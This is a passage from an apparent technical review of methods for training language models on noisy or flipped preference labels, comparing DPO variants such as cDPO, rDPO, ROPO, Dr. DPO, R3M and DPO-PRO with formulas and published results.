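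In this formula, D compares how often the two policies visit each state and take each action there. The usual penalty in reinforcement learning compares only their action probabilities in a given state. The two comparisons are the same for a chatbot that gives one response to one prompt, but they differ when early actions affect later states. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step had similar action probabilities, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range.

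Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in five environments and reported the median true reward over five runs at the best penalty weight. In their chatbot test, a large reward model provided the true reward and a smaller one the learned reward. The glucose figures below are in thousands:

| Penalty | Chatbot | Glucose control |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.16 | −599 |
| KL on actions | 16.81 | −73.4 |
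| Chi-squared on actions | 16.94 | −74.8 |
| KL on states and actions | same as on actions | −48.9 |
| Chi-squared on states and actions | same as on actions | −47.6 |
| Base policy, no training | 16.37 | −72.6 |

For the chatbot, having a penalty mattered far more than the choice of penalty. The difference of 0.13 between chi-squared and KL was smaller than the variation between KL runs, although the chi-squared runs were more consistent. In glucose control, nearly all the improvement came from penalising the states visited. In a simulation of pandemic policy, the best KL penalty did slightly better than the best chi-squared penalty.

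Laidlaw and colleagues expect the distinction to matter for language models that hold long conversations or use tools. A penalty based on how often a policy visits each state is harder to apply, because developers cannot calculate those frequencies. The team instead trained a second network to tell the two policies' behaviour apart and used its output to estimate the penalty.

### Chi-squared penalties and flipped labels

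On common responses, the mixed penalty behaves almost exactly like a stronger KL penalty. In the earlier example of one pair with many labels and a true preference of 90 per cent, the better response gets these probabilities:

| | KL, β = 1 | KL, β = 2 | Mixed penalty, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean labels | 90% | 75% | 76% |
| 30 per cent flipped | 66% | 58% | 58% |

When z is close to 1, φ(z) = z + log z rises twice as fast as log z, so replacing KL with the mixed penalty has the same drawback here as doubling β.

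Biased errors are no easier to fix with the mixed penalty. In the earlier example of hurried judges who favour long answers, the mixed penalty at β = 1 gives the short answer a probability of 45 per cent, again the same as a KL penalty at β = 2.

The mixed penalty is more useful when a wrong label favours a rare response. If the wrong reward in the four-response example had come from a flipped label, the mixed penalty would still have held the worthless answer to 15.5 per cent instead of 53, because the limit on z applies whatever the cause of the error.

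Pairs with a single label need the clipping as well. χPO keeps DPO's logarithmic loss, so without clipping its exact solution would also give the losing response a probability of zero. Clipping the margin at 2R prevents this, but developers do not know R for real preferences.

Laidlaw and colleagues' formula is a further reason not to strengthen a penalty merely because labels are noisy. In the earlier example with three responses, uniform flips shrank the margins but left the rewards evenly spaced. The learned reward is therefore still perfectly correlated with the true one, and the formula gives a penalty of zero. Biased errors can make the correlation low or even negative, and the theorem does not apply when it is negative.

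χPO's guarantee breaks down for a related reason. It relies on the reward model's error shrinking as the number of labels grows. Uniform flips leave an error in the fitted margins that more labels do not remove. A chi-squared penalty can limit how much this error grows when the policy moves to other responses, but it does not reduce the error on the responses in the data.

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SquareχPO*, address this by changing the loss as well. They keep χPO's φ(z) but replace the logarithmic loss with a squared one:

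(2p − 1 − c × label)²

Here p is the policy's implied probability that the first response wins, and the label is 1 if it won and −1 if it did not. When every label has the same known chance ε of being flipped, c is 1/(1 − 2ε), or 2.5 for 30 per cent flips. Multiplying the labels by c corrects their average, so the shortfall again shrinks as 1/√n.

The squared loss also limits the influence of any single label. If the policy implies a 99 per cent probability that a response wins, but the response is labelled the loser, the logarithmic loss is 4.6, and it grows without limit as the policy becomes more certain. The squared difference between the probability and the outcome cannot exceed 1.

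This gives Zhou and colleagues a guarantee even when a share α of the labels comes from an arbitrary source, such as a biased judge. The shortfall then includes an extra term proportional to √α, which does not shrink with more data. Reducing the share of bad labels from 4 per cent to 1 per cent would only halve this term. They believe a better analysis could replace √α with α, but some error would remain, because no one can tell from the labels alone which ones came from the biased judge.

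There is little experimental evidence on any of this. Huang and colleagues trained on the summarisation labels without flipping any, so their results do not show whether χPO keeps its advantage over DPO as the flip rate rises. Zhou and colleagues' work is mainly theoretical, and they describe their experiments as a proof of concept.

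## Label smoothing and loss correction

A developer who knows roughly how often labels are wrong can put that rate into the loss instead of changing the KL penalty. Label smoothing is the best-known way to do this, but when every label is equally likely to be flipped, it shrinks the margins even further. Two corrections restore the margins if the assumed flip rate is close to the real one.

### Three losses that contain a flip rate

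Let m be the margin by which the model favours the recorded winner of a pair, and let ε be the assumed flip rate. DPO's loss is then −log σ(m).

Mitchell proposed conservative DPO (cDPO) in a note in 2023. It gives the recorded label a weight of 1 − ε and the reversed label a weight of ε:

cDPO: −(1 − ε) log σ(m) − ε log σ(−m)

This is label smoothing, because the model trains towards a probability of 1 − ε instead of 1. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the reversed label's loss instead of adding it, then rescale the result:

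rDPO: [−(1 − ε) log σ(m) + ε log σ(−m)] / (1 − 2ε)

Averaged over random flips, this equals the DPO loss on the clean label.

Forward correction leaves the label alone and changes the prediction:

Forward: −log[(1 − ε) σ(m) + ε σ(−m)]

Here σ(m) is still the model's estimate of the true preference. The expression in brackets is the probability of seeing the recorded label after random flips. Wu and colleagues' method for private labels fits its reward model this way.

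In the earlier example, careful judges prefer the better response 90 per cent of the time, and flips reduce this to 66 per cent of the recorded labels. With many labels on the pair and ε set to the true rate of 0.3, the losses settle at these values:

| Loss | Fitted preference | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 66% | 0.66 |
| cDPO | 56% | 0.26 |
| rDPO | 90% | 2.20 |
| Forward correction | 90% | 2.20 |

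Smoothing applies the noise a second time, giving 0.7 × 0.66 + 0.3 × 0.34 = 0.56. rDPO instead undoes the noise, giving (0.7 × 0.66 − 0.3 × 0.34)/0.4 = 0.9. Forward correction solves 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.66 for p, the preference that would produce the recorded labels, and also gives 0.9. Both corrections work whatever a pair's true preference is.

Lukasik and colleagues had already shown in *Does Label Smoothing Mitigate Label Noise?* (2020) that smoothing is equivalent to adding symmetric noise to the labels. Yet they found that it could compete with loss correction when training classifiers on noisy data, so it must have some benefit that the calculation above leaves out. That calculation assumes unlimited labels, and smoothing was designed to stop models from becoming overconfident on limited data.

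Forward correction gives a loss whose average differs from the clean DPO loss, and Chowdhury and colleagues reject it for this reason. However, its minimum is still at the correct preference, and the fitted preference depends on where the minimum is. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* describes forward correction as the exact likelihood under a known flip rate, and cDPO's loss as an upper bound on the forward-corrected loss.

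### A pair with only one label

When a large model memorises the only label on a pair, the three losses behave very differently.

cDPO's loss is lowest at a margin of log((1 − ε)/ε), which is 2.20 for ε = 0.1 and 0.85 for ε = 0.3. Like IPO, it therefore gives β a hold on the exact solution, which DPO lacks. If the reference policy gives both responses equal probability and ε is 0.1, the losing response keeps a probability of 10 per cent at β = 1 and about 1 per cent at β = 0.5.

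The forward loss falls towards −log(1 − ε) as the margin grows, which is 0.36 for ε = 0.3. rDPO's loss has no lower limit. At the same ε, it is about −7.5 at a margin of 10, and each further unit of margin lowers it by another 0.75.

The reason is easier to see after rearranging the formulas. Since log σ(m) − log σ(−m) = m,

cDPO = DPO loss + εm

rDPO = DPO loss − εm/(1 − 2ε)

Smoothing penalises the policy for every unit of margin, while rDPO rewards it. When a pair has many labels, the rewards for the two opposing labels largely cancel. A single label has no opposing label to cancel its reward, and a few labels may not be enough either. If the pair in the example has five labels, at least four of them agree in about half of datasets. That is more agreement than a 30 per cent flip rate produces on average, so rDPO and forward correction both push the margin towards infinity in those datasets.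 Chowdhury and colleagues' proofs avoid this by assuming that the model's parameters are bounded.

The gradient shows how hard a label pushes at each stage of training. DPO's weight on a pair is 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the recorded winner. cDPO subtracts ε from this weight and rDPO adds ε/(1 − 2ε). Forward correction multiplies it by (1 − 2ε)p / [(1 − 2ε)p + ε]. For ε = 0.3:

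| Model's probability for the recorded winner | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | Forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.69 | 1.74 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.65 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.20 | 1.25 | 0.20 |
| 90% | 0.10 | −0.20 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| 99% | 0.01 | −0.29 | 0.76 | 0.01 |

cDPO's weight turns negative once the model is more than 70 per cent sure, which pulls the margin back. Forward correction nearly ignores labels that the model confidently contradicts. This is useful if the model is right, but a model that has become confident in a mistake will also ignore the correct labels that could change its mind.

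rDPO pushes harder on every label, including the wrong ones. At a probability of 50 per cent, each label has a weight of 1.25. If 70 per cent of labels push the right way and 30 per cent the wrong way, the net push is 0.5, exactly what DPO would get from clean labels. DPO itself would get only 0.2 from the noisy ones, and cDPO 0.08.

### What the correction costs

rDPO's stronger updates make its training signal noisier. Chowdhury and colleagues' variance formula implies that random label flips, at rate ε, cause the loss on a pair to vary with a standard deviation of √(ε(1 − ε))/(1 − 2ε) times the margin. This factor is 0.4 when 10 per cent of labels are flipped, 1.1 at 30 per cent and 5 at 45 per cent.

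Their main theorem covers policies whose log-probabilities depend linearly on fixed features of the response, up to normalisation. If the reference policy's responses cover those features well, the error in the fitted parameters is at most proportional to

√(d/n) / (γ β (1 − 2ε))

where d is the number of parameters, n the number of labels, and γ a constant that shrinks rapidly as β grows. Flips therefore raise the number of labels needed by the same factor as in Wu and colleagues' method.

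The formula gives no reason to raise the penalty strength β when labels become noisier. It grows without limit as β becomes very small or very large, so some value in between gives the best guarantee. The flip rate multiplies the whole expression, so this value is the same at every flip rate. The formula is only an upper bound, however, so a developer cannot use it to choose β.

### Film reviews with 40 per cent of labels flipped

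Chowdhury and colleagues tested the losses on GPT-2 Large, which had to continue film reviews from the IMDb website in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier provided the gold reward. The team kept only pairs whose rewards differed by more than 0.1, trained on 10,000 of them, and flipped each label with a probability of 40 per cent. The average gold rewards were:

| Method | 200 steps | 400 steps | 1,000 steps |
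|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clean labels | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| DPO | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| cDPO | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| IPO | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| rDPO | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The standard deviations are close to those expected if nearly every review scored either 0 or 1. DPO's final 0.88 therefore means that roughly one review in eight was negative, while rDPO produced almost no negative reviews.

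In theory, 10,000 labels with 40 per cent flips are worth only about 400 clean ones. rDPO still matched training on clean labels, so the task must be easy to learn from few examples. At this flip rate, rDPO's weights also stay between 2 and 3 on every pair, so each wrong label has almost as much influence as each right one throughout training, but the right ones outnumber the wrong ones by three to two. rDPO therefore roughly preserves the equal weighting that, in Im and Li's analysis, made DPO robust early in training.

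With a separate reward model and PPO, the methods ranked differently than they had with DPO. The average gold reward was 0.78 with the ordinary loss, 0.87 with smoothing and 0.94 with the rDPO correction, compared with 0.99 on clean labels. Smoothing, which had lowered the final DPO score by 0.05, raised the PPO score by 0.09.

The team also trained on Anthropic's dialogue data without adding flips. They chose ε = 0.1 for rDPO because it gave the best accuracy among four values from 0.1 to 0.4, then used the same value for cDPO. Each figure is the percentage improvement in win rate over the model before preference training:

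| Model | DPO | cDPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 22.2% | 18.3% | 24.3% |
| Llama-2-7B | 45.8% | 39.2% | 51.2% |

This matches the DPO results on film reviews, but it is not quite a fair test of smoothing because the team did not tune ε for it.

### Why smoothing might help a reward model but not DPO

In DPO, the margin measures how far the policy has moved, so a loss that shrinks the margin also keeps the policy closer to where it started. In the film-review experiment, the higher-scoring review always won before labels were flipped, and the flips left 60 per cent of the recorded labels correct. With many labels on similar pairs, DPO would fit a margin of 0.41 and cDPO a margin of 0.08. At β = 0.1, for example, DPO would multiply the odds of the better review over the worse one by about 58, and cDPO by only 2.2.

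A smoothed reward model has equally small margins, but its scores still rank responses in the right order. PPO optimises those scores in a separate stage, and with a small enough β even small differences can move the policy a long way. Smoothing also limits how far a memorised wrong label can push a score. At ε = 0.4, a pair with a single label can have a margin of at most 0.41 at the optimum. A reward model trained with the ordinary loss has no such limit, and PPO can exploit whichever wrong responses score highest.

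This explanation is plausible, but nobody tested it in these experiments, and the contrast may partly be chance. DPO's score fell from 0.93 to 0.72 during training, then rose to 0.88. At 400 steps, cDPO was ten points ahead. Limiting memorised margins could evidently help DPO too if ordinary training stops when the score is low.

### Soft labels for reward models

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, varied the smoothing by giving each pair its own soft label. They trained ten reward models on the same data in different orders and averaged their margins for each pair. The average was negative on about a quarter of the pairs in Anthropic's dialogue data, meaning that the models on average preferred the recorded loser even after training on the label.

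To check whether these labels were wrong, the team sorted validation pairs by average margin and asked GPT-4 to relabel them. GPT-4 agreed with 16 per cent of the original labels in the group with the lowest margins, 54 per cent in the group with margins closest to zero, and 96 per cent in the group with the highest. A reward model trained only on the fifth of the training data with the lowest margins scored worse than chance on the validation set. After the team reversed those labels, the same pairs were about as useful as normal data.

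The soft label is σ(average margin). In one pair about studying for a test, the recorded winner was "That's a tough one" and the loser was a paragraph of sensible advice. The average margin was −5.86, so the target probability for the recorded winner became 0.3 per cent, which almost reverses the label. Another pair contained two similar follow-up questions about exercise and got a target of 50 per cent, while a refusal to give out a singer's home address kept a target of nearly 100 per cent.

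Wang and colleagues then trained Llama-2-7B with PPO on the resulting rewards. GPT-4 Turbo compared its responses with those of a model trained on ordinary rewards, using 100 prompts for each test:

| Test | Soft labels won | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 69 | 24 | 7 |
| Helpfulness | 24 | 60 | 16 |
| Summaries of familiar kinds of text | 64 | 8 | 28 |
| Summaries of unfamiliar kinds of text | 61 | 5 | 34 |

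The gain in helpfulness is within sampling error, but the other gains are large. On harmlessness, simply reversing the most suspicious labels did almost as well, with 66 wins and 10 losses, so much of that gain probably came from correcting labels. The method requires ten extra training runs, and it would treat an error that all ten models share as correct.

Zhu and colleagues' *Iterative Data Smoothing* also replaces hard labels with soft ones. It is meant to keep a reward model from overfitting a small number of comparisons, as in their example of the response that won its only comparison. Chowdhury and colleagues note that the method does not address wrong labels.

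### When the assumed flip rate is wrong

Developers rarely know ε. For the pair with a true preference of 90 per cent and a real flip rate of 30 per cent, a wrong value has these effects:

| Assumed flip rate | cDPO | rDPO and forward correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66% | 66% |
| 10% | 63% | 70% |
| 20% | 60% | 77% |
| 30% | 56% | 90% |
| 35% | 55% | 100%, with an infinite margin |

If the assumed flip rate is too low, the corrections remove only part of the shrinkage but still do better than DPO. Setting it too high is riskier. If the assumed rate is 35 per cent, uniform flips could not produce a recorded preference above 65 per cent, so the corrections treat a recorded 66 per cent as certainty. This affects the pairs with the clearest preferences first. A developer who is unsure of the rate should therefore choose a value at the low end of the plausible range.

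The recorded preferences alone do not determine the flip rate, ε. If 66 per cent of labels favour one response, judges might prefer it 90 per cent of the time with 30 per cent of labels flipped, or they might really be divided two to one. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing ε by cross-validation. In their dialogue experiment, they compared accuracy on held-out labels, but accuracy depends only on the sign of each margin, whereas ε mostly affects its size. Held-out labels also contain errors. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the ordinary reward model reached a higher peak accuracy than the denoised ones on the original validation labels, but not on labels that GPT-4 had checked.

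A single average flip rate fits poorly when errors depend on the pair. If the average is 20 per cent but clear pairs have a rate of only 5 per cent, 95 per cent of the recorded labels on a clear pair can favour one response. Correcting those labels for a 20 per cent flip rate makes the margin infinite. On a close pair with more than 20 per cent flips, the same correction is too small.

Biased errors are worse still. In the earlier example of hurried judges, 60 per cent of careful judges prefer the short answer, but it wins only 40 per cent of recorded comparisons. Errors reverse 28 per cent of the votes overall. Correcting for that average rate lowers the fitted preference for the short answer from 40 to 27 per cent, further from the truth. Smoothing instead raises it from 40 to 46 per cent, which still favours the long answer, but less strongly. Using the actual error rate for each answer's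 votes would restore the correct 60 per cent.

### Estimating a flip rate for each pair

*When Human Preferences Flip* proposes FA-DPO, a loss that applies forward correction with a separate flip probability ε for each pair. A logistic regression predicts ε from the two responses' average length, their difference in length, their probabilities under the policy, and their implied rewards. Training alternates between updating the regression and updating the policy.

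If the predicted ε is 0.5, the pair has no effect on the policy. Above 0.5, the gradient reverses and training favours the response recorded as the loser. For example, the weight is −0.3 when ε is 0.8 and the model probability is 50 per cent. cDPO and rDPO instead apply the same assumed rate to every pair.

The paper proves that the loss has the same minimum as training on clean labels, but only if the flip rates are correct. A separate theorem shows that the regression converges quickly if the policy already predicts the true preferences. In practice, the flip rates and the policy's predictions both start out wrong, so the team trained the regression first, using what the policy had learned early on. In tests with 20 per cent of labels flipped, this raised the win rate from 53–77 per cent to 70–83 per cent, depending on how often training switched between the two models.

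Limiting the regression to a few features is essential. If each pair could have any flip rate ε, a single label would fit perfectly whether the recorded winner is better and ε is zero, or it is worse and ε is one. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* shows how little one label reveals about whether it was flipped, even to someone who knows the true preferences. If a label is equally likely to be intact or flipped, the best possible guess is wrong 10 per cent of the time on a pair with a true preference of 90 per cent, and 40 per cent of the time on one with a true preference of 60 per cent. Finding every flip among 100,000 pairs would require margins above about 11.5, equivalent to a preference of 99.999 per cent.

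### Comparisons by other teams

Later papers use cDPO and rDPO as baselines for new methods, so their teams had less reason to tune these two losses well. *When Human Preferences Flip* has the widest range of flip rates. Its win rates compare each trained model with the same model before preference training:

| Model and data | Labels flipped | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
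| Pythia-1B, UltraFeedback | 0% | 67.0% | 66.7% | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| | 20% | 56.4% | 66.1% | 54.9% | 66.9% |
| | 40% | 64.4% | 67.1% | 57.8% | 69.8% |
| Pythia-1B, Anthropic dialogue | 20% | 30.0% | 62.3% | 53.6% | 82.9% |
| | 40% | 26.9% | 49.1% | 54.1% | 78.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, UltraFeedback | 20% | 62.9% | 64.5% | 59.8% | 65.1% |
| | 40% | 56.1% | 56.1% | 55.9% | 68.5% |
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 20% | 45.8% | 47.8% | 44.8% | 61.4% |
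| | 40% | 35.4% | 34.6% | 36.7% | 59.0% |

Here smoothing often beats rDPO, the reverse of Chowdhury and colleagues' result. The kind of noise may explain the difference. The team scored each pair with a logistic model of its features and flipped every label whose score exceeded a threshold. Pairs with certain features therefore always had wrong labels, as they might with a biased judge, and rDPO pushed the policy harder in the wrong direction on all of them. These flips also suit FA-DPO, which is designed to detect this kind of pattern. FA-DPO's lead might be much smaller with human errors that length does not predict.

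In *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested what they call rDPO on four models with seven to nine billion parameters. Their formula is actually cDPO, because it adds the reversed label's loss instead of subtracting it and leaves out the division by 1 − 2ε. If their code follows the formula, the results are evidence about label smoothing. The average score on two automatic chat tests, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, rose from 40.7 to 42.0 for Llama 3 and from 39.5 to 44.2 for Qwen2.5, but fell from 64.6 to 64.4 for Gemma 2.

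The same team flipped labels at random while training Mistral-7B with SimPO, a variant of DPO that uses no reference policy. Adding their version of the correction raised the average score from 24.9 to 25.9 with 10 per cent of labels flipped, and from 23.1 to 24.1 with 20 per cent. Both gains are within the tests' margin of error and far short of the full recovery that rDPO achieved on film reviews.

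The two losses are also easy to confuse in practice. According to the *TRL documentation*, Hugging Face's popular library for preference training uses the same parameter, `label_smoothing`, to set the flip rate for both cDPO and rDPO. A second setting determines whether the library smooths the labels or corrects for flips, which have opposite effects on the margins.

Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, compared both methods with ordinary DPO on UltraFeedback without adding flips. They used three models and seven sets of prompts, and a score of 50 per cent means a draw with DPO:

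| Model | cDPO, average win rate | rDPO, average win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 46% | 51% |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 46% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46% | 48% |

cDPO lost to DPO in 18 of the 21 comparisons. This fits the calculation that smoothing weakens what a DPO policy learns from labels that are mostly right. The rDPO column is harder to interpret, because Cho and colleagues attribute that baseline to Park and colleagues, who developed a different method with the similar name R-DPO.

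## Losses that discount suspect pairs

Loss correction needs the rate at which labels are flipped, which developers seldom know. Other methods use the model's own predictions to identify suspect labels. If the model assigns a high probability to the response labelled worse being the better one, these methods reduce the label's influence, discard the pair or train on the reversed label.

Ordinary DPO does the opposite, because it weights each pair by 1 − p, where p is again the model's probability for the recorded winner. Suppose every pair has a clear winner, random errors flip 20 per cent of the labels, and the model ranks every pair correctly with 90 per cent confidence. Each flipped label then has a weight of 0.9 and each correct one 0.1. The flipped labels supply 69 per cent of the total weight, up from 20 per cent at the start of training, when p is 50 per cent for every pair.

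### Symmetric losses and ROPO

A loss is symmetric if its values for a label and for the reversed label always add up to the same constant. The simplest example is 1 − p. If a pair's loss with the correct label is L, its loss with the flipped label is 1 − L, and the average over random flips at rate ε is

(1 − ε)L + ε(1 − L) = ε + (1 − 2ε)L

Because the loss is symmetric, flipping labels at a uniform rate ε shifts and shrinks it but does not move its minimum, as long as ε is below one half. This holds even if ε is unknown. However, the minimum lies at complete certainty, so the loss preserves which response judges prefer but not how strongly they prefer it. If 60 per cent of careful judges prefer one response, the loss is lowest when the model prefers it 100 per cent of the time.

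Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, combine this loss with DPO's:

[4α/(1 + α)²] × [−log p + α(1 − p)]

Liang and colleagues use α = 14 in their main experiments. Only the second term of their loss is bounded, so the whole loss still grows without limit as p, the model's probability that the label is correct, approaches zero, though a quarter as fast as DPO's. The weight on a pair peaks when p is about 46 per cent and falls to a quarter of that peak as p approaches zero. They keep the DPO term partly because it leads to softer preferences, which may be fairer to minorities.

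ROPO also filters the data. Partway through training, it discards the 20 per cent of pairs with the largest losses. For each discarded pair, it samples new responses to the same prompt from the model, pairs them with the two original responses, and always records the original response as the winner. It keeps the new pair with the smallest loss.

DPO's loss is poor at distinguishing correct labels from flipped ones when preferences are weak. Liang and colleagues prove that, with 30 per cent of labels flipped and true preferences of 60 per cent, a correct label is guaranteed a smaller loss than a flipped one only if the model's probabilities are within four percentage points of their final values. For the symmetric loss, they need only be within 50 points. Since the final values under this loss are 0 and 100 per cent, this means that the model must already rank the pairs correctly.

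Among the fifth of TL;DR summarisation pairs with the largest ROPO losses, 60 per cent had flipped labels, compared with 34 per cent when pairs were ranked by DPO loss. ROPO is the better filter, but 40 per cent of the pairs it would discard had unflipped labels.

The team tested each part of the method on Mistral-7B with UltraFeedback, flipping labels uniformly. GPT-4 compared the responses with those of an older OpenAI model:

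| Method | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90.6% | 86.2% | 82.7% |
| ROPO loss only | 89.2% | 87.6% | 86.3% |
| With filtering | 89.4% | 88.2% | 88.1% |
| With filtering and new pairs | 91.1% | 88.6% | 87.7% |

Used alone, the loss lowered performance by about a point when no label flips were added and raised it by nearly four points when 40 per cent of labels were flipped. With flipped labels, the loss contributed about twice as much as filtering, although Liang and colleagues call filtering the most effective part.

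ROPO's lead was much larger on summarisation. With Llama-2-7B and 40 per cent of the preference labels flipped, its summaries beat those in the dataset 79 per cent of the time, against 35 per cent for DPO. ROPO also led by 22 percentage points without added flips, and Liang and colleagues attribute this lead to errors already in the data. The new pairs may also have contributed, because they give ROPO training data that DPO lacks.

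### Dr. DPO

The method in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, called Dr. DPO, discounts suspect pairs without discarding any. Its loss is

−β′ log(average of p^(1/β′))

This loss multiplies DPO's weight on each pair by p^(1/β′), where p is the probability the model gives to the pair's label, and divides the result by the average of that factor across pairs. At β′ = 1, the factor for a label with a probability of 10 per cent is a ninth of the factor for one with 90 per cent. A smaller β′ discounts suspect labels more, and a very large β′ makes the loss nearly identical to ordinary DPO.

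The paper derives the Dr. DPO loss from distributionally robust optimisation, which normally trains a model against the worst data distribution within some distance of the observed one. It describes Dr. DPO in these terms, but the formula instead chooses the reweighting under which the labels look most plausible. A true worst case would put more weight on pairs with large losses, including those with flipped labels. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) does use the worst case, but its purpose is to keep a model useful when its users' preferences differ from those of the people who supplied the labels.

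At β′ = 1, Dr. DPO's loss is lowest where the average p is highest, so it has the same solution as the symmetric loss. When β′ is larger and each pair has many labels, Dr. DPO multiplies DPO's fitted margin by β′/(β′ − 1). In the earlier example, where the true preference is 90 per cent and 30 per cent of labels are flipped, β′ = 2 doubles the margin from 0.66 to 1.33, which raises the fitted preference from 66 to 79 per cent. Halving β in ordinary DPO would produce the same policy.

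With plentiful labels, Dr. DPO acts like a weaker KL penalty. It can do more when labels are scarce, because its weights affect which labels the model learns first. That difference may matter, since lowering β did not make up for flipped labels in the paper's test. GPT-2 Large trained with DPO on film reviews with 40 per cent of the labels flipped still did worse at a lower β than a model trained on clean labels.

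### R3M's correction for each pair

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, give each pair its own correction δ. Their method, R3M, assumes that most labels need no correction and minimises

−log σ(m + δ) + λ|δ|

where m is the margin in favour of the recorded winner. The penalty λ keeps δ at zero unless the label is implausible enough. For a given margin, the best correction is

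δ = max(log(1/λ − 1) − m, 0)

For a pair with a margin of −2, DPO gives the label a weight of 0.88. With λ = 0.2, R3M sets δ to 3.39, which raises the label's predicted probability to 80 per cent and reduces its weight to 0.2. R3M corrects every implausible label this way, so it is equivalent to capping DPO's weight at λ.

The designs differ in how they treat labels that the model strongly rejects. The table gives each weight relative to that of a pair on which the model is undecided:

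| Model's probability for the recorded winner | DPO | ROPO, α = 14 | Dr. DPO, β′ = 1 | R3M, λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.98 | 0.28 | 0.04 | 1 |
| 10% | 1.80 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 1 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| 99% | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

Bukharin and colleagues prove that the squared error in the learned reward is at most proportional to (s + k)/n, where s is the number of corrupted labels, k the number of prompt–response combinations and n the number of labels. The bound approaches zero only if the corrupted share of labels does too, so it does not show that the error vanishes at a constant flip rate. The theorem sets the penalty to 1/n in a loss averaged over n pairs, which is λ = 1 in the formula above. Every δ is zero at that value, so the guarantee applies equally to ordinary training and cannot explain why R3M would do better.

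The experiments are more informative. In three simulated robot tasks, the team trained reward models on noisy comparisons of short clips, then trained the robots with PPO. A score of 1 means that a robot did as well as one trained on the true reward. Each entry gives the average over ten runs with the ordinary loss, then with R3M:

| Errors in the labels | HalfCheetah | Ant | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
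| Mostly on close pairs, highest setting | 0.79 → 0.89 | 0.53 → 0.66 | 0.36 → 0.65 |
| Judges overweight the end of each clip, highest setting | 0.69 → 0.79 | 0.77 → 0.82 | 0.52 → 0.54 |
| Labels reversed on the clearest 25% of pairs | 0.09 → 0.21 | 0.21 → 0.26 | 0.08 → 0.16 |

R3M improved every average here, though results varied a lot between runs. Training still failed with R3M when the errors were in the clearest pairs, presumably because the reward model never learned enough to identify those errors.

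In the language experiments, the team trained Llama-2-7B with DPO and had Claude 3 Sonnet judge 800 responses per task. Without added label flips, R3M raised the win rate over the reference policy from DPO's 57.2 per cent to 63.5 per cent on dialogue, and from 60.0 to 62.3 per cent on summarisation. SLiC reached 62.6 per cent on dialogue, and its gap to R3M is within the variation between runs. Filtering pairs by the margins of a first DPO model did slightly better than R3M on summarisation, at 63.2 per cent, but required training twice. R3M also beat DPO when the team flipped 10 or 20 per cent of the labels at random.

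R3M applied a correction to 1.2 per cent of the dialogue labels and 10.8 per cent of the summarisation labels, and Claude agreed with those labels less often than with the rest. These shares depend on λ, so they are not estimates of the flip rate.

### DPO-PRO's worst case

Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, do use a true worst case, but only for the preference on each pair. Their method, DPO-PRO, starts from a soft label q, the estimated probability that the first response is better. An imagined adversary may replace q with any probability p̂ that satisfies

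(p̂ − q)² ≤ ρ q(1 − q)

The adversary always moves q against the model's current preference. A larger ρ allows a larger move, and the move is largest for soft labels near 50 per cent. Kim and colleagues show that the resulting loss is exactly

DPO loss + c|m|, where c is usually √(ρ q(1 − q))

If the adversary would move q below 0 or above 1, c is smaller. DPO-PRO therefore reduces to a penalty on confident predictions, and the penalty is stronger when the recorded preference is weak. Unlike ROPO or Dr. DPO, it does not discount a label when the model disagrees with it.

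The penalty shrinks margins, as label smoothing does. At ρ = 0.1, a soft label of 90 per cent gives a fitted preference of 81 per cent. Any soft label between about 35 and 65 per cent gives a margin of zero.

With ordinary binary labels, q is 0 or 1, so c is zero and DPO-PRO is the same as DPO. To get soft labels, Kim and colleagues suggest averaging several annotators' votes or asking an AI judge repeatedly. A developer can also smooth the binary labels, but then every pair gets the same c.

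They tested the method on Phi-3-mini with UltraFeedback, using a reward model's preferences as the truth. To add noise, they mixed each soft label with its reverse, which shifts it as uniform flips at the same rate would. The win rates compare the trained model's responses with the preferred responses in the dataset, first according to the reward model and then according to GPT-4o-mini:

| Method | Reward model: no noise | 0.3 | 0.6 | AI judge: no noise | 0.3 | 0.6 |
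|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.8% | 28.2% | 21.8% | 43.8% | 36.2% | 27.0% |
| Dr. DPO | 29.4% | 29.1% | 21.4% | 44.9% | 38.8% | 25.5% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 32.6% | 27.8% | 22.0% | 43.2% | 35.2% | 28.8% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.03 | 31.3% | 27.7% | 23.2% | 41.7% | 33.3% | 29.0% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 27.2% | 27.0% | 24.1% | 40.3% | 33.5% | 28.0% |

No method did best throughout. According to the paper's text, DPO-PRO led at every noise level when judged by the reward model, but both Dr. DPO and ordinary DPO did better at a noise level of 0.3. The most cautious setting, ρ = 0.1, also lowered the score on clean data by about three points on both measures.

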